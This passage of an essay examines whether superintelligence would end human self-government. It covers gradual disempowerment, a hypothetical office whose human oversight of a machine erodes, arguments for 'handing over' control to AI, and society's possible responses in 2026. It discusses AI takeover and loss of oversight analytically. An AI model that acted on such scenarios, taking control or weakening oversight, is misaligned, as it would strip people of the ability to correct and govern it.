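Nielsen's comparison with bacteria is also less comforting than he intended, because it is only about survival. Bacteria have no elections, budgets or anything else that corresponds to control of their own affairs. And the niches are less separate than he hoped, since machines and people need the same land and energy.

Nielsen's two reasons for expecting a limited AI also have different consequences for human control. People remain in charge if a machine is unable to take over, but if it is able and doesn't want to, they are in charge only until it changes its mind. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master who never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. On that view, people living beside a superintelligence with no interest in taking over would already have lost some of their freedom, though they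 might never notice. A superintelligence could still be unable to take over, since, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, being capable of something is different from having the power to do it.

### How people might give control away

A dominant AI, as Nielsen defined it, "seizes control", but people may also hand control over a little at a time because each step is convenient. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase to mean the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines take over the work that gave people that influence. They argue that this could happen even if there is no sudden jump in what machines can do and no machine plots to gain power.

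Their argument has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them serving people. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and these systems also can't run without human work and thought.
3. If machines do the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some existing incentives already reward harm to people, and machines may follow those incentives more effectively than people do.
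5. The three systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one makes a loss in the others more likely.
6. If people lose influence over all three, they may become unable to command resources or affect what happens, and eventually unable even to keep themselves alive.

Much depends on the second half of step 2, the reliance on human work, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. In the economy, for example, anyone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of farmers, lorry drivers and baristas are paid to provide it. Most customers can pay them because they are paid to work too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, so firms mostly make what households want. If machines did the work, the wages would stop, and so would much of this spending. Builders would then choose between flats and data centres according to which customer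 could pay more.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms in this direction even if their managers would prefer to keep people. A company that has a person check every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. Machines are also easy to copy, and employers don't have to pay them a minimum wage or make social security contributions for them. People may speed up the change by preparing for it. Students who expect machines to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, so employers will have fewer people to hire and more reason to buy machines.

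Culture also depends on people, though less obviously. The paper treats recipes, beliefs and customs as things that survive only if people keep passing them on. A useful recipe spreads because it feeds the families who use it. A harmful ideology can spread too, but if it ruins the community that holds it, it tends to disappear along with that community. This safeguard has been brutal, but it has limited how much harm ideas could do. If machines wrote, recommended and repeated most of what people read, an idea could keep spreading even after it had ruined the people who believed it.

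The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories about Sydney became part of the text on which companies trained later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems. Sydney thus spread partly through machines, but it did little harm, and it first spread because people found it fascinating and wrote about it.

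States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives governments a reason to build schools, so that taxpayers are skilled, and to grant rights, so that soldiers are willing to serve. Even a dictator needs police who will obey. In Leipzig in October 1989, some 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the armed men sent to stop them held their fire. Machine police would not hold back in this way unless somebody had designed them to.

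Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxes, already show what a state might be like without this dependence. Their rulers have less need to listen to their citizens, and can use the money to keep the army and wealthy families loyal. Kulveit and colleagues think taxes on AI profits could have the same effect as oil revenue.

### Does being needed give people power?

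Being needed gives people power only when they can refuse to work without suffering something worse, so being able to strike matters more than being useful. Plantation owners in the Americas depended completely on enslaved workers, yet those workers had almost no say in anything.

Pensioners are the opposite case. Few employers or generals need them, yet politicians in rich democracies are careful not to upset them, because they vote. Norway has lived partly on oil since the 1970s but has remained a democracy, probably because it already was one when it found the oil. These examples suggest that institutions can keep serving people who are no longer needed, at least for some decades.

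But today's pensioners have allies whom people would lack if everyone lived like a pensioner. The workers who pay for pensions have parents and expect to grow old themselves. People also count the votes and staff the courts and the police. If machines did all this work, people would have only the vote to protect their interests, without the help they now get from taxes, strikes and the conscience of officials. The theory is therefore stated too confidently, but it describes a situation that no existing democracy has faced.

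### Why one loss leads to another

If machines take people's jobs, voters could use the state to correct the economy by taxing the companies that own the machines and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues agree that this might relieve poverty, but they think it would shift the problem to the state. A government that once needed its citizens' taxes would now be supporting them, and citizens would lose the leverage of being able to stop working. If the government then ignored them, they would have to rely on public opinion to restrain it. But public opinion depends on culture, which by then may consist largely of material that machines produce for well-funded companies.

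The economy, government and culture can each influence the others. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape both government policy and public opinion about smoking. A company that profits from replacing workers would have similar reasons to lobby against taxes on machines, and if it won, it would have more money for the next campaign. People could lose control in this way without anyone intending it. A manager may use machines to cut costs, a minister to speed up services, and a lonely man to have someone to talk to in the evenings.

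Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power, in which people may still live well, from an absolute loss, in which they may not.

| System | Relative loss | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer, but machines make more and more of the economic decisions | Machines outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable |
| Culture | Human art flourishes at the edge of a culture that machines mostly make | People can't follow the culture around them, or it exploits their weaknesses |
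| State | People vote, but machines draft, interpret and carry out the laws | The state looks after its own survival, under rules that people can't understand |

The step from the second column to the third is the weakest part of the argument. People who were still rich and could still vote would have many ways to object when food became expensive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes such scenarios for leaving out collective action and opposition. The relative loss is easier to believe, because people might not see anything to object to.

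### The falling share of wages

If machines were already weakening workers' economic influence, it might show in workers' share of income. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that labour's share of American GDP had stayed around 60% for over a century. More recent figures look less stable. Wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That put the United States on course for its first year below half since records began in 1929.

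A second official measure covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. It fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since that series began in 1947. The two measures count different things, so 52.8% on this one in one quarter and 49.6% on the other in the next don't show a collapse.

The timing makes AI an unlikely main cause. The second measure fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% at the start of 2026 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*), and it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. So at least nine of the 12.5 points were lost before people began using chatbots for work.

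There are several other explanations for the recent fall in workers' share of income. The economist Gregory Daco, quoted in Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), attributes the productivity gains behind it to a decade of ordinary automation, to capital spending, and to firms that hired too many people after the pandemic and then held back on hiring. Phillips adds that workers' bargaining position has worsened markedly over the past five years or so. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). But he saw signs that it was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors, and he warned that a few winning companies might take most of the gains.

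Workers' share of income can also fall while their pay rises. If a firm earns $100 and pays its workers $60, then earns $140 and pays them $70, their share has dropped from 60% to 50% but their pay has risen by a sixth. A falling share is what a relative loss of economic power would look like, so the figures are consistent with the theory. But the share that workers lose goes to shareholders, who are also human. So far, influence has shifted from many people to fewer, which is serious for a democracy but is not a loss of human control.

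A better sign would be the share of large decisions that machines make without anyone checking them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring this, along with how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. It would also help answer the strongest economic objection to their theory, that somebody must own the machines and the owners can tell them what to do. If one machine runs an owner's fund and others run her companies, she has every legal right to give orders, but it is harder to say whether she is still deciding anything.

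### A hypothetical office

In an invented example, ten officials in a county office decide who gets help with their rent. The county installs a machine that reads each application and recommends an answer. Under the rules, the officials make the decision and may overrule the machine whenever they like.

| | Year 1 | Year 4 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Applications a week | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
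| Time available for each | 21 minutes | 21 minutes | about 1 minute |
| Times they overrule the machine each week | 80 | 10 | fewer than 1 |
| Overrulings that prove correct | 50 | 2 | nobody checks |

In the first year, the officials catch more mistakes than they make. By the fourth, the machine has improved so much that eight in ten of their overrulings wrongly harm someone. The officials notice this and sensibly become more reluctant to interfere. The county also notices, and stops replacing officials who leave. By the eighth year, the two who remain have never judged an application without seeing the machine's recommendation.

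People may stop deciding their own affairs even while a rule still lets them overrule the machine. If nobody has the time or the skill to use that right, it gives them no control over what the machine decides.

People who almost never disagree with the machines can still be making the decisions, if they would disagree when they had reason to. A head baker who tastes every batch and throws one away perhaps twice a year still decides what leaves the bakery.

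We could test whether the officials still decide by asking what would happen if the machine went wrong. Suppose a faulty update makes it reject nearly everyone who has moved house in the past year. In year 1 the officials would spot the pattern within days and fix it. In year 4 they probably still would, since they read the files and remember what a fair decision looks like, though they might spend a week wondering whether there was a good reason for the rejections that they had missed. In year 8 they would approve the rejections at one a minute. By this test they stopped deciding somewhere between year 4 and year 8, because of a series of staffing choices that nobody thought of as affecting who decides.

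The officials' loss of control barely shows in how often they overruled the machine. That rate fell by seven-eighths in the first three years, when they were still in control, and barely changed afterwards, when they lost it. Hurricane forecasters may be near the stage the officials reached in year 4, since they still have the skill to depart from the machine's predicted path but seem to do worse, on average, when they do.

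The officials could lose agency without everyone losing it. The elected county council could still test the machine on a few hundred old cases each year and replace it if it failed. Agency would then have passed from the officials to the councillors, who arguably should have had it anyway. The councillors would lose it too only if they relied on the same machine, or a similar one, to tell them whether the tests were fair and what the law required. Kulveit and colleagues fear something like this at the national level, where people would keep formal sovereignty and elected politicians would nominally make the decisions, while machines advised them on which laws to pass, drafted those laws and carried them out.

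### Handing over on purpose

Some people think humanity should deliberately hand over control once it has built a machine good enough to deserve it. Supporters and critics call this "handover". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting someone at a large AI company who expected an AI to rule people permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. This person would have preferred a different outcome but saw no alternative, and thought it much better than everyone dying.

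Teslo objects that even the hopeful version leaves people almost no room for self-determination. They would be comfortable, but they could no longer choose the direction of their civilisation. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to the arrangement. She also asks how anyone could establish that the machine was benevolent, though her first objection would apply even if it were perfectly good.

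She takes the opposing view mainly from the blogger Scott Alexander. If people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it fully shared their values, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's, and arrange the world as it saw fit. On this view, handing a decision to a better judge is itself a decision, and often a wise one. People do this all the time. A couple who can't agree on how to divide a house go to an arbitrator. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates because they don't trust themselves to do it before an election. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore whatever he said when he heard the Sirens. Someone who could never do such things would have less control over her life, because she would have to do everything herself, even when others could do it much better for her.

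People can have agency without making every choice in person. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, dislikes the idea of a future in which AI does everything essential, but mentions a friend who had Claude optimise a computer-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, a game he had never run. After a couple of days of prompting, the friend had a world record. The achievement may be hollow, but whatever it shows about his skill, he kept his agency, because he chose the goal, could have stopped at any time, and got what he wanted.

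But the everyday examples have limits that a handover would lack. The arbitrator divides one house. Parliament can change the central bank's powers by passing a law. The sailors untied Ulysses once they had passed the island. In each case a person or the public lets somebody else decide for a particular purpose, and can take that power back. Permanently handing over the choice of all future purposes is a different kind of act. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a person can't use his freedom to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that justified letting him choose.

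Handing over the future also raises a problem of consent. A patient who lets her surgeon decide is risking her own body, but only some of the people alive would choose a handover, and those not yet born would have no say. Williams (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that the idea is extremely unpopular with the public, but that Teslo estimates 30% to 40% of people working on AI safety support it. Her estimate is a personal impression, and she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks. If it is roughly right, the people closest to the decision want something very different from those who would have to live with it. Williams also reports that Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic supports a handover, but Williams doubts that he means it.

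A supporter could answer that a truly benevolent machine would know all this. Asked to arrange the world, it might give most decisions back to people, hold elections and intervene only to prevent catastrophes. That world would be much better than the one Teslo fears, and daily life in it might feel freer than it does now. But people would still hold their powers by permission, like Pettit's slave. Reasonable people differ on how much that matters if the permission never ends, and their answers probably depend on whether they value self-government for its results or for itself.

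In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that most AI companies know a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligence at all. If he is right, a handover would hardly be a real choice once superintelligence existed, because every other option would be at least as bad. The decision that mattered would have been the earlier one to build it.

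### A comfortable world that people don't run

People could have a good life by most measures and still be unable to change the arrangements they live under. Suppose everyone is healthy, has enough money and has as much company as they want, but machines make every decision beyond minor everyday ones. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural side of such a future to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America today, who in some ways have more means than ever to make and share their art but have little influence over the states they live in.

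One might object that most people have never had much say in the direction of history. A medieval peasant didn't choose his king, his religion or his rent. If his descendants live comfortably and don't choose their rulers either, many of them might have lost very little, especially if they can still choose where to live and whom to marry.

Humanity would have lost the ability to change its mind. Whole peoples have lost control of their affairs before, but to other people, and many eventually got it back. The British ruled much of India for nearly two centuries with the help of Indian clerks, soldiers and taxpayers. When Gandhi asked Indians in 1920 to stop cooperating, he could hope to make the country ungovernable because the British depended on the people they ruled. Refusing to cooperate would not put the same pressure on machines that needed nothing from people.

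A lasting loss of agency would therefore be a breakpoint even if people lived comfortably, because it would meet the test of who decides as fully as any event could. The loss would also have to happen fairly quickly, though a couple of centuries could be quick enough, as it was for the industrial revolution. The case is much weaker if people could still take the decisions back. A society that delegated nearly everything but kept the legal right and the practical ability to undo this would still govern itself, though in a different way.

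### Could lesser machines be enough?

The machine in the hypothetical office only had to be better than the officials at judging applications for help with the rent, and cheap enough that the county preferred it. That doesn't require superintelligence, and neither does most of the argument for gradual disempowerment. An employer replaces a worker when a machine does the job well enough for less money, and oil revenue has made some rulers independent of their citizens without any intelligent machines.

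People could lose control of their affairs without superintelligence, but probably not if machines fell far short of human ability. If machines could do only half of all jobs, people could still strike, boycott and refuse orders in the other half, and their work there might become more valuable. To remove people's leverage nearly everywhere, machines would need roughly AGI and dexterous robot bodies, because they would have to match people at nearly everything, including the skilled manual work that robots still did badly in 2026.

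Superintelligence would matter most for whether people could regain control. With an ordinary machine in the office, the county could hire new officials and have them practise on old files until they could check its work again. This might take a year or two, and applicants would suffer some extra mistakes in the meantime. With a superintelligence, no amount of training would enable officials to check its work unaided. The county could still switch it off and go back to human judgement, but every family wrongly refused after that could say that the machine would have got it right.

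## Could society's response make, delay or prevent the break?

In the hypothetical county office, nobody protested as eight of the ten officials' jobs disappeared. Real officials might have gone on strike, and families who were denied help with their rent might have sued. If such responses decide whether a break comes, superintelligence alone would not be enough to cause one, because people could have responded differently.

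### Does technology leave people a choice?

Technological determinism is the view that technology drives history and society adapts to it. Jedlička describes a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. In the weak form, society also influences technology, but less than technology influences society. If the strong form were true, a superintelligence would bring about the same break whatever people wanted, while under the weak form people could change the date and the details but would struggle to change the direction.

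In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) tested Karl Marx's claim that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. He thought inventions come in a roughly fixed order, since different people often make the same discovery independently and nobody in 1700 was trying to get power from the atom. But he found that machines only partly determine what kind of society follows. A steam-mill needs workers who turn up at fixed hours and managers who supervise them, but it doesn't need capitalists, since the Soviet Union ran similar factories without any. Heilbroner borrowed the term "soft determinism" for this position. He also thought that technology seems like an outside force mainly in societies where markets push inventions forward and public control is still weak. Stronger institutions could therefore reduce how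 much technology determines the kind of society that follows.

The military historian Roland (2009), in *War and Technology*, rejects determinism and compares technology to an open door that people can choose whether to pass through. He takes the image from the medievalist Lynn White, who argued that the stirrup helped to produce feudalism in Europe by letting armoured knights fight with lances on horseback. White called the stirrup a catalyst because it would have had different results in a different society. Roland adds that people also choose whether to open the door, since someone has to invent the technology.

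This image suits a stirrup better than a superintelligence. A stirrup does nothing until a rider uses it, but a machine with its own goals might act without anyone using it. If it did, people could choose only whether to build it.

### When refusing is too expensive

Even when people do have the second choice, rivals can make refusal very damaging. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that technology opens the door but military and economic competition "forces us through". If a new technology gives one country an advantage, the others have to adopt it or risk losing their resources to that country.

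Roland's own example of the chariot supports Dafoe. Chariots appeared in the eastern Mediterranean in the eighteenth century BC, and states either adopted them or stopped competing in wars. Roland stresses that chariots lost their dominance soon after 1200 BC, so that dominance was never a law of nature. But the decline came some five centuries after chariots appeared, too late to help states that had refused to adopt them.

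Dafoe's main case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, the government brought gun-making under central control and paid gunsmiths not to make guns. Japan fell far behind, though Dafoe exaggerates in saying the technology was forgotten, since some gunsmiths went on making matchlocks. The policy lasted until 1853, when Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and demonstrated the damage his cannon could do to the shore. Within about fifteen years a revolution had begun to modernise the country. Japan could refuse the technology for two centuries largely because the sea protected it. A country that refused superintelligence would have no comparable barrier against rivals who could reach it through computer networks.

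Societies can sometimes refuse a technology for decades. Many countries banned the cloning of human babies after Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned one. A country doesn't lose wars or export markets by refusing to clone babies. Refusing superintelligence would probably be more like refusing the steamship, which could put a country at a military and commercial disadvantage, so an agreement not to build superintelligence would need some way to check that rivals were complying.

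### Friction and stones in a river

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued that a "simple resistive term" can remove any singularity. In physics, such a term represents something like friction, and it keeps a quantity finite where a simpler equation would make it infinite. Benford expected the friction to come from glitches, power failures and other people. He thought most of humanity would take no part in a singularity and would hardly notice if a few people went beyond it. He also thought those few would need protection from "outraged humanity", because envy is eternal. These two claims seem inconsistent, since people who hardly noticed would have little reason for outrage.

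His mathematical claim is too strong, because some kinds of friction remove an infinity and others only postpone it. The table shows the earlier example of hyperbolic growth with friction added, where x starts at 1 and time is in years.

| Resistance | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | dx/dt = 0.1x² | Infinite in year 10 |
| In proportion to x | dx/dt = 0.1x² − 0.05x | Infinite just before year 14 |
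| In proportion to x³ | dx/dt = 0.1x² − 0.001x³ | Levels off at 100 |

Resistance keeps x finite here only if it eventually grows faster than the force driving growth. Even then, people could live through a break before the curve levels off. In the last row, x takes about eight years to rise from 1 to 5 and only about two more to rise from 5 to 50.

Vinge replied that some barriers that seem immovable may be misconceptions. If he was also right that the new minds would soon have their own infrastructure, people would have the most power to resist early on, while they still supplied the machines' electricity.

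Kurzweil thought resistance would hardly matter at any stage. Max More suggested to him in 2002 that change might provoke a cultural rebellion, in the name of stability or out of fear of the unknown. Kurzweil answered, in More and Kurzweil, that two world wars and the Cold War had not made "the slightest dent" in the underlying trends. He compared ethical and legal objections to stones that a river flows around.

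The comparison to water flowing around a stone fits progress as a whole better than it fits one invention. American utilities stopped ordering nuclear reactors in the late 1970s, and the economy grew anyway by burning coal and gas. France went on building reactors, so the American halt didn't stop the technology either. But for decades the United States got far less nuclear power than its engineers had planned. Superintelligence is one invention, so objectors could stop it without stopping progress in general, though they would have to block every way of building it.

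### A break caused by expectation

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks most forecasts of AI treat society as more passive than it is. He lists several social mechanisms that could change AI's course.

| Mechanism | Example | Possible effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Customers wrongly believe that a bank is failing, withdraw their money, and so ruin it | Fear or enthusiasm changes policy, whatever the machines can really do |
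| Mobilisation and countermobilisation | English workers broke textile machines in 1811–12 | People who lose work to AI organise against people who live off it |
| Path dependence and lock-in | An 1846 law settled which railway gauge Britain would use | Early choices about design and rules become hard to reverse |
| Divergence between countries | The EU, China and the United States regulate AI differently | AI spreads at different speeds and with different results |
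| Attachment and reactance (an urge to win back a threatened freedom) | In one study, children bonded with home robots within days | Some people defend their machine companions, while others rebel against machines that manage them |

He uses this list to criticise Kulveit and colleagues' theory of gradual disempowerment, which he says includes only the kind of feedback in which one loss of influence leads to another. Feedback can also counteract a change, as when a thermostat switches the heating off in a warm room, and societies often behave this way. Workers who lose their jobs, for example, can form a union or a party. He also doubts that the loss would be worldwide, because countries with different institutions would probably respond differently.

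His historical examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. The textile workers failed to get rid of the machines. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on its use, but the studios still needed writers. If machines could write every script, a strike would not hurt the studios. Protest is therefore most likely to succeed before machines have taken over the work, so people would have to act on what they expect to happen.

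Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in social life caused by society's response to the expected approach of superintelligence, perhaps before any such machine exists. The response has to be powerful enough to redirect the development, use or governance of AI, so backlash, protest or delay alone is not enough. It could speed up, slow down or stop development. People frightened by a prediction of superintelligence could thus prevent it from coming true. If the prediction went unheeded, the social break and the one brought about by superintelligence itself might both happen, one after the other.

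The idea of a social singularity usefully separates two events that most writers treat as one. But redirecting the development of AI takes much less than changing the terms of human life. Suppose every country agreed to license large data centres, and superintelligence never came. That might count as a social singularity, but it would pass none of the four tests, because people would work, age, vote and plan for their children much as before. A world war over who controlled the data centres might pass some of them.

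Jedlička doesn't claim to predict when an upheaval would come, and he concedes that a failed revolt could strengthen the people in power. He also concedes that events might follow the path of gradual disempowerment for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. In a footnote he adds that a superintelligence might foresee social upheavals, and might even start or steer them. Under the mechanisms he describes, people therefore have much more hope of changing the outcome before a superintelligence arrives than afterwards.

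### Had a social singularity begun by the end of 2026?

Many of the people who reacted to AI in 2026 may have been reacting to the machines they already had rather than to the ones they expected. To tell the difference, we can ask whether they would have done the same if everyone had known that AI would never improve again.

Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in the autumn of 2026 (Business Standard, *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*, 2026), while overall undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6% (National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends*, 2026).

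In a KQED interview about earlier figures, a researcher at the National Student Clearinghouse attributed the fall partly to AI and partly to a shortage of international students. The shortage is unlikely to be the main cause among undergraduates, because the Clearinghouse found that the number of international undergraduates rose by 3.9% in the spring of 2026. It matters more for graduate students, whose numbers in computing fell by 27% in two years. Other sciences were losing graduate students too. *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026) reports the drop for science, engineering and health together. *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (The EDU Ledger, 2026) also mentions limits on federal graduate loans.

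The undergraduates were probably reacting to existing coding tools and the shortage of entry-level jobs. The National Student Clearinghouse noted that enrolment in engineering and the health professions rose significantly in the spring. Students who expected a machine to be smarter than everyone by the time they graduated would have little reason to switch from software to civil engineering.

The resignations are better evidence for Jedlička. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that public attention to the risk then surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk, so such fears must be about later machines. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports,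 also quit. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), he called the company's culture "broken", a complaint about the present as much as the future. Neither departure visibly redirected development, and both companies released stronger models in November.

The lawsuits offer evidence for both sides. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged delusions and given dangerous medical advice (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They could have brought the same case if AI had stopped improving that day. After the heads of several AI companies publicly supported slowing development, chatbot subscribers sued in September, alleging that this support amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made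 illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). In that case, fear of future machines prompted talk of restraint, which then prompted the lawsuit, much as Jedlička's second mechanism would suggest.

A bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress would have let the government block a model if it could show a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Neither bill had yet become law. A rule that took effect in November restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The Chinese company Moonshot expected to take twice as long between major releases if it lost that access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese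 AI model development* (2026). Of these measures, the chip rule was the most likely to slow development, but it came out of rivalry between countries and would slow only one side.

By Jedlička's standard, no social singularity had clearly happened by December 2026, but responses to existing AI could still grow into one. He points out that when companies lay people off, whether the public blames AI matters more politically than whether AI was responsible. A movement that began over lost jobs could end up restricting the most advanced research.

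### Who gains from calling it inevitable?

Expecting superintelligence can also speed up its development by attracting investment, and some people profit from this. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay from December 2025, O'Sullivan describes a "manufacture of inevitability". He notes that forecasters have long placed human-level AI a couple of decades away, which is close enough to justify huge investments now but far enough away to delay holding anyone to account. He takes technology leaders who say that nobody can stop progress to mean that nobody can stop them. Money then goes to the companies racing to build superintelligence, researchers follow it, and other kinds of AI are left short of both.

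O'Sullivan thinks this talk also draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as the close monitoring of warehouse workers. He would like citizens' assemblies to have real power over contentious uses of AI, and public or cooperative ownership of some of the computers that run it. He argues that people can debate AI policy without understanding the technology, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines.

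The borrowing of 2026 fits his account. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank of England warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). Investors were betting on what AI would become, though many may have hoped only for useful office software rather than superintelligence.

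A forecast can be true even if people profit from it, and Good and Vinge made theirs decades before anyone could sell shares on the strength of them. O'Sullivan's view of superintelligence as speculation is also less convincing now, because machines were proving famous theorems within a year of his essay. His question about who gets to decide is still as important as it was. Dafoe answers this kind of criticism by saying that campaigners need an accurate picture of what they can change, or they will waste their effort where competition will cancel it out. That is sensible advice, but Dafoe works for one of the competitors, and the companies' own decisions to race are part of the pressure he describes.

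### If superintelligence provokes the response, is it still the cause?

If nearly every society would respond to superintelligence in the same way, the response is part of how superintelligence produces the break. Similarly, if a theatre catches fire and people are hurt in the rush for the doors, the fire caused the injuries even though the crowd did the pushing, because almost any crowd would have run. Roland (2020), in *Is military technology deterministic?*, concludes that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic, but a response can be reliable without being inevitable.

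If ten different countries were given the same superintelligence and all lost control of their affairs within a generation, it would be reasonable to blame the machine. If only six lost control, and the other four kept it because they had strong courts or had forbidden machines to run the police, the machine would not have been enough by itself. Competition makes it more likely that all ten would lose control, since a country that held back might lose to one that didn't. But people could change that competition by treaty, so it is more like a contributing cause than a fixed background condition.

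Society could also respond before a superintelligence exists. If two governments went to war over a superintelligence that neither had built, their expectations would have caused the war, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank. If a treaty stopped anyone from building the machine, the treaty would have prevented the break, but we would not learn what the machine would have done.

Resistance after the machine arrives bears most directly on whether superintelligence is enough by itself. If people could refuse indefinitely to let it run their affairs, the break would depend on their consent. But if they could refuse only until it had its own power stations and factories, they would delay the break by some years, and the machine would still cause it.
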